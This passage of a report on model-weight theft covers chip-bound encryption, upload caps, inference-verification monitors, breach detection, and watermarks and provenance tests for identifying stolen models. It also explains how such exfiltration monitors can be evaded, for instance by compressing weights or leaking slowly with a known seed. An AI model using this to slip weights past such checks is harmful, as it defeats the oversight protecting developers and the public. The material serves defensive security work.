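A developer should therefore assume that a patient thief can undo these safeguards. The safeguards may still delay someone who has the weights but little skill. That delay shrinks the longer the copy goes unused, because better training tools become available to everyone.

### Weights that run only on approved chips

A developer that encrypts its weights can also control which machines ever receive the key:

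1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form.
2. A machine that needs to run the model proves which chip it has and what software it is running, using a secret that the manufacturer put in the chip. Engineers call this remote attestation.
3. The developer's key server checks the proof against a list of approved chips and software.
4. If everything matches, the server sends the key in a form that only that chip can open, and the chip decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

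A thief who bought the same kind of chip still couldn't use the stolen weights, because he would need the developer's server to release the key.

Good encryption should last for decades, so a thief who waits has to hope for a leaked key or a flaw in the chip. In October 2025, for example, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack required physical access to the machine, so the risk is greatest where the developer relies on another company's staff and buildings.

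Decrypted weights run on any suitable hardware, so the protection is gone if they leak. The developer can issue new keys and remove a faulty chip from the approved list, but neither step affects the leaked copy. The film industry had this problem with DVDs, which it encrypted so that only licensed players could read them. In 1999, programmers extracted a key from a poorly protected software player and released a program that could copy the films, and the industry couldn't change the discs it had already sold.

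In principle, a developer could train a model to work properly only with a secret key stored in the chip, so a thief would need the key even if he had the decrypted weights. In 2020 Abhishek Chakraborty and colleagues did this with small image-recognition models, whose accuracy fell by more than 70% without the key. But there seems to be no public demonstration on a large language model, and a thief with enough data and computing power might retrain the weights to work without the key.

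Tying weights to chips is most useful against thieves who reach a storage system, a backup or a transfer drive. It helps less against an intruder who controls an approved machine while the model is running, or against a state that can tamper with chips before delivery.

### Fixing software and screening DNA orders

The measures described so far come too late for a model someone has already stolen, and they have no effect on open models with the same abilities. Reducing the harm such models can do helps in both cases, even if nobody knows about the theft. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that governments and companies should prepare in this way because they can't permanently keep a capability from spreading.

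The argument is strongest for software, where defenders can use newer models than the stolen one, sometimes before release, as with Mythos Preview. If defenders first find a share d of the flaws the stolen copy could find, and a share u of the affected machines get the fixes, a fraction 1 − du of the original openings remains.

If defenders find 90% of the flaws but only 60% of machines get the fixes, 46% of the openings remain (1 − 0.9 × 0.6). Finding every flaw would reduce this only to 40%, whereas getting the fixes onto 90% of machines would reduce it to 19%. Installation matters in practice too, since WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Some hospital equipment and industrial machinery can't be updated without being replaced. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes slow installation more dangerous.

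One defence against biological misuse is to screen DNA orders. Many DNA suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works the same way whether the customer's plan came from a stolen model, an open one or a textbook. But screening has been largely voluntary in much of the world, and one careless supplier can undermine the others' checks. Screening also doesn't stop a state with its own laboratories, or an attack that needs no ordered DNA.

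Suppliers also have to update their screening software as AI improves. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past this software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

Critics of this approach object that biological defences improve too slowly, and the covid vaccines are evidence for this. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first widely tested vaccines received approval in record time that December. But at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A freely downloadable model might match a stolen one within months. Even a vaccine developed at record speed would come too late, and nobody can start developing one for a new virus before knowing what the virus is.

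The objection is right about vaccines, but some defences don't depend on knowing the virus. Governments can require DNA screening, monitor waste water for new diseases, improve ventilation and stockpile masks before any model is dangerous. These measures take years and cost a lot, so starting them when a capability first appears would be too late. For biology, it makes sense to start now and also to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of models, which could delay its spread. For hacking, filtering looks less promising, but giving defenders access a few months early can help them substantially.

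### How each measure changes while a copy lies dormant

| Measure | Cost | Attackers it affects most | Effect of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving knowledge out | Little extra computing, some loss in related subjects, a new training run for existing models | Criminal and terrorist groups or lone insiders without experts and data (OC3 and below) | Fades as the holder collects data and training methods improve |
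| Safeguards meant to resist retraining | Usually cheap, but some damage ordinary ability | Unskilled holders (mostly OC1 and OC2) | Weak at first and fades further |
| Tying weights to chips | Special hardware, slower changes, reliance on chip makers | Thieves who get only encrypted files; least reliable against OC4, OC5 and insiders with access to running models | Stays constant until a key or the decrypted weights leak, then disappears |
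| Preparing society | High, and mostly paid by people other than the developer | Anyone who needs vulnerable software or ordered DNA; states can avoid more of it | Grows if defenders keep working |

The entries on attackers and time are judgements, since no experiment has followed a stolen model through years of storage. OC1 and OC2 attackers would rarely have the hardware to run a frontier model, so safeguards that stop only them are even less useful.

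The measures also have different deadlines. A developer has to decide on filtering before pretraining begins, and it needs suitable chips before deploying the model. Software makers and DNA suppliers can keep improving their defences until the holder starts using the copy, and an early warning of the theft would help them.

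## Detecting the copying, and what it means to find nothing

Copying terabytes takes time, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Once the copying is over, the developer can only search the records it kept. If it finds nothing, how reassured it should be depends on what the records cover and how far back they go.

### What to record

Few programs have reason to read a weight file. A server that answers customers loads the weights when it starts and then works from memory, a backup job runs on a schedule, and a researcher opens a checkpoint to begin an experiment. If an account that has never opened a checkpoint reads a whole one on a Sunday night, someone should call the account's owner. The security team can spot an unusual read only if it knows what normal ones look like. In April, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations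 to establish a baseline of normal network traffic, according to *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026).

Records kept on the server itself can miss copying done from outside it. Many servers are virtual machines, simulated computers that share the same hardware, and whoever controls the layer underneath can copy a machine's disk without logging in to it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on a year of break-ins that the Google-owned company investigated, describes intruders who took password databases this way without interacting with the security software on the copied machines. A developer therefore also needs records from its storage and virtualisation systems.

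The volume of outgoing data is another signal. A terabyte leaving an archive that normally sends almost nothing stands out, but it is much easier to miss in the traffic from servers that answer customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that these servers often send hundreds of gigabytes a day.

Staff access records show who could read the weights, who did, and who approved it. They are most useful for detecting insiders, who read the weights through legitimate accounts. An insider's reads may look suspicious only when compared with their assigned work or resignation date. Mandiant found that North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities, went undetected for a median of 122 days.

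Decoys produce fewer false alarms than any of these. A decoy is a fake weight file, password or access key that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so almost every alarm is worth investigating. If a storage system holds one real checkpoint and four convincing fakes, an intruder who can't tell them apart has an 80% chance of opening a fake first. An insider who knows which file is real will avoid the others, so the company should tell very few people where the decoys are.

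Symantec, a security company, caught criminals this summer with a decoy, a fake AI service that appeared to have no protection. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes how attackers who wanted a free model to run their break-ins sent it their complete instructions. The decoy also logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people looking for open models or trying stolen keys. It received so many because it was on the open internet. A decoy deep inside a developer's network should receive none, so a single request there would be a stronger sign of an intruder. But Symantec's success is weak evidence that a decoy would catch a state's intruders, who are more careful than criminals who scan the whole internet.

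### The arithmetic of upload limits

An upload limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) made an early case for it. Weights are much larger than most secrets, such as emails or source code, so a company might be able to set a cap that is high enough for everything its customers need but too low for a thief to take the weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives the simplest version. If the only wire out of a machine carries at most 100 GB a day, even an intruder with full control of the machine can't take more than that. The draft SL5 standard puts its cap in hardware so that an intruder who has taken over the servers' software can't raise it.

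Two formulas show what a cap achieves:

days to copy = file size ÷ the daily outflow an intruder can use

chance of escaping notice = (1 − p)^days

Here p is the chance that the defender notices the copying on any one day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculated an example for a model of 1.8 trillion weights that serves text to the public. The model's file is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 TB. They assume that an intruder could copy out at most 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day, or 600 MB, without standing out. Copying the whole file would then take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. With p = 0.1%, the thief would have a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.999^6,000).

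The result changes greatly if the thief can shrink the file. At one 32nd of the size, copying takes 188 days and the chance of success is 83%. Brown and colleagues call a 32-fold reduction extreme. In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion weights lost less than two percentage points on a general-knowledge exam after a 16-fold reduction, but one with 7 billion fell from 70.5% to 48.5% after a roughly tenfold reduction, in a somewhat different test. Nobody has published a trial on a frontier model's weights. Even so, a cautious defender should not assume that a thief must move the full 3.6 TB.

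Brown and colleagues also call their value of p "highly situational", and the answer depends on it heavily:

| Chance of being noticed each day, p | Thief's success, full file (6,000 days) | Thief's success, file 32 times smaller (188 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 83% |
| 0.5% | Practically zero | 39% |
| 1% | Practically zero | 15% |
| 2% | Practically zero | 2% |

Better monitoring can therefore make up for a smaller file. But the formula overstates the defender's chances in one respect, because it treats each day as an independent chance to detect the copying. Monitoring that can't see the intruder's route will miss him every day. If there is an even chance of such a blind spot, the thief's chance of success is at least 50% however long the copying takes. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they also leave out the extra risk a thief takes by being more active, which understates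 the defender's chances.

Slow copying also reduces the model's value to the thief. In the earlier worked example, a model had a 90% chance of staying useful from one month to the next, so its chance of still being useful after 188 days would be only about 52%.

The cap can't go below what customers need. A reply under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* calls it a core assumption that a company's normal outflow is roughly the same scale as its weights. Sending pictures, sound and video makes that assumption less likely to hold. By Brown and colleagues' figures, a user who receives one image a day as well as text takes 51 times as much data as a user who receives only text. If the intruder can use the same share of that data, the time needed to copy the full file falls from 6,000 days to 118. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the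 ones that assemble and send the finished product, so that the model's limit can stay close to what text requires. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues propose compressing the text before it leaves, which allows a lower cap for the same number of customers.

Anthropic already uses preliminary controls on outgoing bandwidth, which its *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, lists among more than 100 security measures. A network cap doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive or protect another copy on a partner's servers, so it works best for a company that already keeps its copies in a few guarded places.

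### Checking a server's answers

A company that serves customers has to send them answers, and an intruder who controls a server could hide data in those answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers against a second, trusted server. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Given the same weights, question and seed, the trusted server should choose the same tokens. If it chooses different ones, someone has tampered with the first server or something has gone wrong with it.

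For a model with 30 billion weights, the paper estimates that this check would limit a thief to less than 0.5% of the outgoing data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, which is a large difference for a company that sends millions of answers a day.

False alarms are the main difficulty because honest servers disagree too. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and where two tokens are almost tied, that can change the choice. In tests on four models, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of ordinary answers. They therefore don't raise an alarm over any single mismatch. Their monitor keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at 1 and changes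 after each answer:

new total = old total × [1 + λ(A − q)]

A is 1 if the answer contains a kind of mismatch that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. The cautious estimate q is an upper limit on how often honest answers contain one. The weight λ controls how strongly each answer counts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers. On honest traffic the multiplier averages 1 or less, so the total has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Adding 0.5% for the chance that q is too low limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring runs. (The full method averages seven such totals, each with a different threshold for what counts as a suspicious mismatch.) The guarantee holds only while the customers' questions and the serving software stay like those used to set q.

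Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each model. Against an intruder who didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never on honest traffic. They also tested the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, setting it to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. That version never detected this attack but raised an alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier rule, since Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine evidence over time.

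An intruder who knew the seed did better. At the highest leak rate tested, the monitor caught him in every stream on two of the models but almost never on the other two. Evading the monitor slowed the leak. On the model where he always escaped, he leaked at most 0.03 bits per token, so a one-terabyte file would take roughly 260 trillion tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates might slow bulk theft enough but wouldn't prevent the loss of small secrets. One such secret is the key to an encrypted copy that a thief has already stored, which is a strong reason to keep keys in hardware that the server answering queries can't read.

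### How long intruders stay hidden

For break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from entry to discovery (dwell time) was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage cases it was 122 days. Both figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true typical time is probably longer, especially for the best attackers.

The victims found the evidence themselves in 52% of the cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers want payment, the attackers told the victims 44% of the time. A thief who plans to keep a copy of the weights for later has no reason to tell the victim about the theft.

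The longest stays in Mandiant's data involve BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used by suspected Chinese spies against law firms and technology companies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports an average stay of 393 days. The intruders favoured firewalls and similar devices that can't run ordinary security software. In several cases they used valid credentials to download whole collections of a company's internal source code. Model weights stored behind the same kind of login would be exposed in the same way.

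The SolarWinds operation shows that a large intrusion can leave few noticeable signs. The intruders entered the software company's network in September 2019 and spent that autumn testing whether they could alter its software. Customers began receiving the infected update in March 2020. In June the intruders removed their tools from the machines where SolarWinds built its software, so for the next six months a search of those machines would have found much less. Network monitoring at thousands of organisations missed the intrusion. One customer, the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered it in December when it looked into an unfamiliar phone that someone had registered to an employee's account.

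Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, holds access to American infrastructure, apparently to disrupt it in a future conflict. CISA (2024) and its partner agencies reported signs that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for at least five years. SC Media's *China-linked Salt Typhoon infiltrated state National Guard network* reports that officials at the National Security Agency and the FBI later said Volt Typhoon had "really failed" to persist in American networks. The same day, news broke that another Chinese group had been inside a National Guard unit's network for nearly a year.

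The officials' claim looks weaker now that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen have revealed, in October 2026, a second network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had used to hide its most sensitive intrusions. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that the group began building it before the FBI took down its first one in December 2023, and that in several cases the group erased or altered victims' logs. The officials may have been right about the intrusions they knew of. Lumen's lead researcher was more careful, saying his own findings "should not be interpreted as a complete census", according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which cites CyberScoop.

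### Logs that don't go back far enough

Suppose a developer discovers that an intruder has been in its network for nine months, but its network logs only go back six. The developer has no record of the first 90 days. At 40 GB a day, the intruder could have copied out 3.6 TB in that time, the full size of the model in Brown and colleagues' example. Six months of logs that show no copying can't rule this out.

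Many companies keep logs for only 90 days. BRICKSTORM intrusions went undetected for an average of 393 days, which would leave 303 days without records, long enough to move the same file at 12 GB a day. Yoder and colleagues often couldn't establish how the intruders had got in because the records from that time had expired. Mandiant warns that companies in this position may have to assume the worst and tell their customers so. For an AI developer, that would mean treating the weights as stolen without knowing whether they were.

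Keeping detailed traffic records for years is expensive, but daily totals are enough to show whether enough data left to be a model. They wouldn't show what the data was. One line per machine per day, with the total data sent and where most of it went, takes about 100 bytes, or less than half a gigabyte a year for 10,000 machines. Since a stolen copy may stay in storage for years, it makes sense to keep the totals for as long as the weights could do harm.

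An intruder can also delete logs. Mandiant recommends sending them immediately to a separate central system, so that a copy survives even if the intruder controls the original machine, and raising an alarm whenever a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. A hardware upload limit also helps, because it applies whether or not anyone kept a log. With a limit of 5 GB a day, at most 450 GB, an eighth of the file, could have left during the 90 days missing from the logs. That would be somewhat reassuring, unless the thief could shrink the file to fit within the limit.

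### Finding and removing footholds

Alarms alone won't find an intruder who has stopped doing anything, so security teams have to go looking. Yoder and colleagues found no malware or internet addresses reused between BRICKSTORM's victims, which makes a list of known bad files a poor guide. They recommend searching for behaviour that doesn't fit. Together with ordinary practice in cleaning up a break-in, their advice gives roughly this sequence:

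1. List every device on the network, including firewalls, storage systems and machines that someone should have switched off years ago.
2. Scan the devices and their old backups. In several cases the intruders had already deleted the backdoor, and investigators found it only in a backup.
3. Look for odd behaviour, such as a firewall that logs in to office computers, a virtual machine that someone copies and deletes within the hour, or an administrator account that exists for one morning.
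4. Save images of the affected machines, because rebuilding them destroys evidence of what left.
5. Close every foothold at the same time, rebuild the machines, and replace all the passwords and keys the intruder could have seen.
6. Keep watching for months.

Defenders have to remove all the footholds at the same time because intruders keep spares. Yoder and colleagues typically found one main backdoor and at least two in reserve. At one victim, the intruders planted a new backdoor after the investigation had begun, timed to stay silent until a date months ahead. A team that closed the case after a few quiet weeks would have missed it. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), backdoors of this type routinely survive both a restart and standard cleaning.

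Finding all of them takes time, and the intruder may be copying files throughout. At 40 GB a day, he could copy another 560 GB during a two-week search. The developer can block outgoing data from its weight storage while it searches, but this may alert him. Investigators might prefer to watch a little longer for most stolen data, but blocking first seems better for weights, because a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one, and nothing can undo the theft once the copy is complete.

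When Google published the BRICKSTORM findings in September 2025, it warned that companies running searches like these might keep finding traces of old intrusions for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

Removing an intruder's footholds does nothing about files the intruder already has, as at Cursor. When FireEye found the SolarWinds intruders in 2020, they had already taken the private hacking tools it used to test its clients' defences. FireEye couldn't get the tools back, so it published hundreds of detection rules to help others recognise them. A developer whose weights were stolen would likewise need some way to recognise its model in use. Brown and colleagues tested a code hidden in the weights for this purpose.

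### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a developer has searched properly and found no sign of theft. Let t be the chance it gave to a theft before searching, and d the chance that its monitoring would have caught one. If it has investigated and dismissed every false alarm, the chance that a theft happened anyway is:

t(1 − d) / [t(1 − d) + (1 − t)]

With t = 10% and d = 60%, this is 0.04 / 0.94, or 4.3%. The clean record has more than halved the estimate and still leaves about 1 chance in 23. The result for other detection rates is:

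| Chance that monitoring catches a theft | Chance of a theft despite a clean record |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The detection rate varies by thief. A system that catches 90% of criminal gangs might catch only 10% of top-priority state operations. Finding no theft would then nearly rule out a gang but be almost no evidence against theft by a state. Mandiant's 52% can't be used as d, because it is a share of discovered intrusions only.

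A developer can estimate d by asking its own testers to copy a dummy file of the right size and counting how often the security team notices. If the team caught six out of ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88% with so few tests, which puts the remaining chance of a theft anywhere from about 8% down to 1%. The testers should also be as skilled as the thieves the company worries about, which is hard to arrange if those thieves are the best state attackers.

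Short logs also lower d. If a theft was equally likely at any time in the past nine months and the search relies on six months of logs, a 60% detection rate becomes 40%, and the remaining chance of theft rises from 4.3% to 6.3%. Searching the same logs again adds little, because a second team will mostly miss what the first one missed. A search that uses different evidence, such as decoys or the hardware's own count of outgoing data, adds much more. If it also caught 60% of thefts and its misses were unrelated to those of the first search, a second clean result would lower the chance from 4.3% to 1.7%.

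A company's public statement that it has "no evidence" of theft means little unless the company also says which systems it searched and what dates its logs cover. Fireworks had to revise such a statement in November.

A period without visible misuse is even weaker evidence against a theft. Suppose a thief who escaped notice is equally likely to have stored the copy or to be using it, and that outsiders would by now have recognised one in ten of the copies in use. Seeing no misuse then lowers the chance of a theft from 4.3% to 4.1%. It also raises the chance that any stolen copy is dormant from 50% to 53%, because outsiders can recognise only copies in use.

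## Recognising a stolen model in use

The more of a suspicious model an investigator can examine, the more she can prove about it. If police seize a drive, she has the weights. If someone sells access to the model online, she can ask it questions but can't inspect its weights. Often she will have only text, such as a batch of fraudulent emails. Almost every method of recognising a stolen model depends on something the developer did before the theft.

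### With the weights in hand

An unaltered copy is easy to identify. The developer can record a checksum for every checkpoint it saves and later compare it with the checksum of the suspicious file. A checksum is a short number computed from a file's entire contents. The comparison fails if the thief has trained the model further, because training changes many weights and changing even one changes the checksum.

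Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test that still works after further training. A model's weights start as random numbers, and training never quite erases that starting point. The test looks for it in this way:

1. Take the same layer from both models, and pair each internal unit in one with the most similar unit in the other.
2. Check whether the paired units are in the same positions. In related models they mostly are, while in unrelated models the pairing looks like a random shuffle.
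3. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance that two unrelated models would match at least this well, and combine the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs out of 210, with p-values below about 10^−307. One of the related models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of what its parent had been trained on. To check for false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data with the same method but different random starting points, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

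The p-values are exact only if the models meet certain assumptions about design and training, and a thief who disguises a copy can violate those assumptions. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for disguised copies and for models whose designs differ. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated pairs looked like those expected by chance. It still identified a related model after the researchers replaced individual layers with newly trained ones.

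To prepare for these tests, the developer only has to keep the original weights. It might not need all of them for the first test. Each layer gives a valid p-value by itself, so a company that deletes an old model could in principle keep one or two layers as evidence, which a thief couldn't run as a model.

Descent tests can also separate theft from distillation. A distilled student starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher. But *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, includes 64 distilled models among the modified versions in its benchmark. An accuser therefore has to know whether a test also detects distillation before calling a positive result proof of theft.

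### A different code for each copy

A descent test can show that a model came from the developer, but not which of the developer's copies the thief took, because ordinary copies of a checkpoint are identical. A forensic watermark is a hidden code written into the weights of one copy to distinguish it from the others and show whose it is and where it was taken.

Brown and colleagues tested a watermark based on spread-spectrum coding, a technique that *TATTOOED* (2022) had already applied to neural networks. The developer chooses R weights and gives each bit of the code a secret pattern of +1s and −1s, one per weight. It then scales the pattern by a small number, γ, and adds it to the weights if the bit is 1 or subtracts it if the bit is 0. To read the bit, the developer multiplies each weight by its number in the pattern and sums the results. The pattern contributes a signal of size γR to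 this sum. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving noise of about σ√R, where σ is the typical spread of the weights in their layer.

Brown and colleagues set γ, the amount by which each bit changes a weight, to 6σ/√R, where σ is the typical spread of the weights and R is the number of weights chosen to carry the mark. If the developer spreads every bit over all R weights, as in *TATTOOED*, the signal starts out six times as strong as the noise. With a million chosen weights, each bit would change a weight by only 0.6% of the typical spread, so the mark should barely affect the model.

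Researchers wrote a 128-bit code, giving the exact time and the data centre or server, into one layer of a small model. This took a tenth of a second on one chip. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens of instructions and answers. When they read the code back, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the code exactly.

The margin may be narrower than that result suggests. Their error-correcting code adds 64 check bits, which can repair about seven wrong bits. If the layer holds only the 128-bit message and its check bits, a 3% error rate means about six wrong bits out of 192, so a slightly higher rate could produce more errors than the code can repair. Also, 1.2 million tokens is only about nine books of text, and O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 250 times as much when they tried to restore dangerous knowledge to a filtered model.

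Brown and colleagues tested only one layer, assuming the others would behave similarly, and they didn't test the mark against anyone trying to remove it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that most watermarks of a related type survive ordinary changes to a model but not a malicious user who knows the method. It is therefore sensible to use both kinds of test. If the mark's code is gone, a descent test can still identify the model, and the developer could show that the copy was unauthorised but not who had leaked it.

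Suppose a company keeps a model at six sites and writes a new code into each site's copy on the first of every month. After two years it has used 144 codes. In 2029, investigators find a stolen copy carrying the fourth site's code for March 2027. The thief must have taken it no earlier than 1 March 2027. If the company replaced every copy carrying that code on 1 April, the theft happened at the fourth site in March, and the investigators have one set of access records to search instead of 144.

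Old copies can make a code misleading. If a backup with the March code survived until September, the thief could have taken it at any time until then. If staff moved the March copy to another site without writing a new code, the code identifies the wrong site. The company also needs a register of codes that lasts as long as the weights could do harm, and the people who guard the copies shouldn't be able to read it. Even a perfect result identifies only a place and a period, not the thief. For example, twenty employees and a supplier may have had access to that site in March.

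A model without the mark is very unlikely to match a code by chance. Each of its bits is effectively a coin toss, so the chance that at least 118 of 128 bits agree with a given code is below 1 in 10^24. Even when the model is checked against 1,000 codes, the chance of a false match is below 1 in 10^21. A mix-up in the register is a far more likely source of error.

If the developer marks every layer, investigators may be able to identify a stolen copy from just one. This could help when a thief tries to sell the weights or extort the developer, because the thief will probably have to show a sample.

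### Questioning a model from outside

When a suspected model is available only as a service, an investigator can send it questions and study the answers. The clearest evidence comes from questions that the developer has secretly trained the model to answer in an unusual way. Banerjee suggests a hidden passphrase that makes the model respond in a way no other model would.

Researchers have tried several versions of this. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses two of them for comparison. One has eight questions made of random characters, all with the same random answer, and counts a model as a match if it gives a single correct reply. The other has 1,024 ordinary questions with slightly odd answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and requires a minimum number of correct replies. An unrelated model will give a few of these answers by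 chance. If it gave the odd answer 1% of the time, it would do so on about ten questions, and the chance of it doing so on 30 or more would be less than one in a million.

Secret questions don't help identify a checkpoint stolen before the developer added them. They also stop being secret once the developer shows them to a court or the public. A developer that expects to investigate more than one theft should train several sets of questions into the model and reveal one set at a time.

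A developer that planted no secret signal in its model during training may still be able to identify a stolen copy from the order of its training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on the tendency of models to memorise recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The test measures the probability the suspect model assigns to a large sample of the developer's training texts, and checks whether texts from later in training tend to score higher. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model's scores should be independent of that order, so the test gives an exact p-value.

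Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 further-trained versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 1 in 100 million in all but six cases. The correlations are very weak, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text, about 100,000 tokens for one family of models and 5 million for the others. It works best when the service reveals the probabilities of its words, but the researchers could also estimate these from ordinary replies.

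The trace lasted through a great deal of later training. In one model, it was still detectable after a further 2.3 trillion tokens, though detection took 256 million tokens of queries and the p-value rose to just under 1 in 10,000. The results were weakest for small models, and further training had also made three of those clearly worse at predicting text.

For this test, the developer must keep its training texts and a record of their exact order, even if it has deleted the weights. It can let an outsider check the result by sharing only part of this information, such as the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles.

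If the developer has neither secret questions nor a record of the order, an investigator can measure how often two models give the same answer. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) sent random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and compared the first token of each reply. They also compared the suspect with several unrelated control models, and concluded that it was derived from the parent only if it agreed significantly more with the parent than with any control. In tests on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, they found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models they flagged were derived. They mostly assumed that nobody was trying to hide the relationship.

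Such methods get less reliable when the possible parents resemble each other. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) lists distinguishing models of the same family as an important unsolved problem. *FLIPS* (2026) describes a method that used 32 questions to choose among 237 variants of 25 models and picked the right one 77% of the time. For variants it had not seen before, its accuracy was only a little more than twice that of guessing. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious method that narrows a list of possible ancestors until it can't statistically tell the remaining ones apart. An investigator might then have to report that a model came from one of three checkpoints.

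Methods for identifying current models vary widely in how often they raise false alarms. *CertClaim* (2026) compares methods for checking whether a coding service runs the model it claims to. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed model, one method wrongly flagged 67% of honest services and another 11%. Two others flagged none of the 36 honest services, but with so few services their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9.7%. Those two also missed about one in seven substituted models at a setting meant to allow 1% false alarms.

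Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for a search. If an investigator screens 1,000 services and only one runs a stolen model, she should expect about ten false alarms. General similarity can suggest which services to examine more closely, but it is not enough to justify an accusation.

A service can also give matching answers without a stolen copy, by passing its customers' questions to the developer's own model through a stolen or resold account, as underground sellers already do. This is less serious than stealing the weights, but no test of answers alone can rule it out. To check, the developer can send the service a distinctive question and look for it in its own records and those of its cloud partners. If the question isn't there but the service still gives the secret answer, a stolen copy becomes much more likely.

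### Text with no model to question

A company that serves a model can watermark its text by slightly favouring certain words as the model writes. This doesn't help identify a stolen copy, because the thief runs the model with his own software and can leave that step out. The investigator has to look for traces that come from the weights.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of recognising a model from its text. The first relies on the fact that models sometimes repeat short phrases from their training data, more often from data they saw late in training. It counts the phrases that the found text shares with each part of the training data, and checks whether later parts share more. With 1.28 million tokens of text from an unaltered model, about ten books, the median p-value was 0.025. With 19.2 million tokens, it fell to 0.0003. Such a test might show that a large number of posts on a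 social network came from one model, but it couldn't show whether that model wrote a particular email.

Their second method needs far less text. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from near the end of training and repeats the last part several times, with the data in a different order each time. This produces siblings that are almost the same as the real model. If the found text is noticeably more probable under the real model than under its siblings, it probably came from the real one. In tests on a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens, or about a page of text, gave a median p-value of 0.0014. But the results varied widely, and a quarter of the trials gave a p-value above 0.06, which most researchers would not count as evidence. The tests used only two siblings, and more would make the results steadier.

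Further training quickly weakens this test. In experiments on tiny models, it stopped working once the model had received extra training equal to 1% of its original training, even with 32,000 tokens of text. For a frontier model, repeating even the last 1% of training to make each sibling would be expensive, and each sibling would be about as capable as the original and as worth stealing. The test also requires keeping the late checkpoint, which a careful company would otherwise delete.

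Recognising the model in a text doesn't prove theft either. If millions of people use a model through its developer's service, most of its text comes from that service. A match is stronger evidence of theft if the developer has never released the model. For a released model, the developer would have to search its own records for the text, and those may be incomplete because of privacy agreements with customers or short retention periods.

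### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The leak of Meta's LLaMA model shows how little an identifying mark may matter in practice. Meta began offering the model to approved researchers on 24 February 2023, and according to *Runaway LLaMA*, it leaked on the message board 4chan a week later. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta asked websites to take the files down. By then people were already running the model on their own machines.

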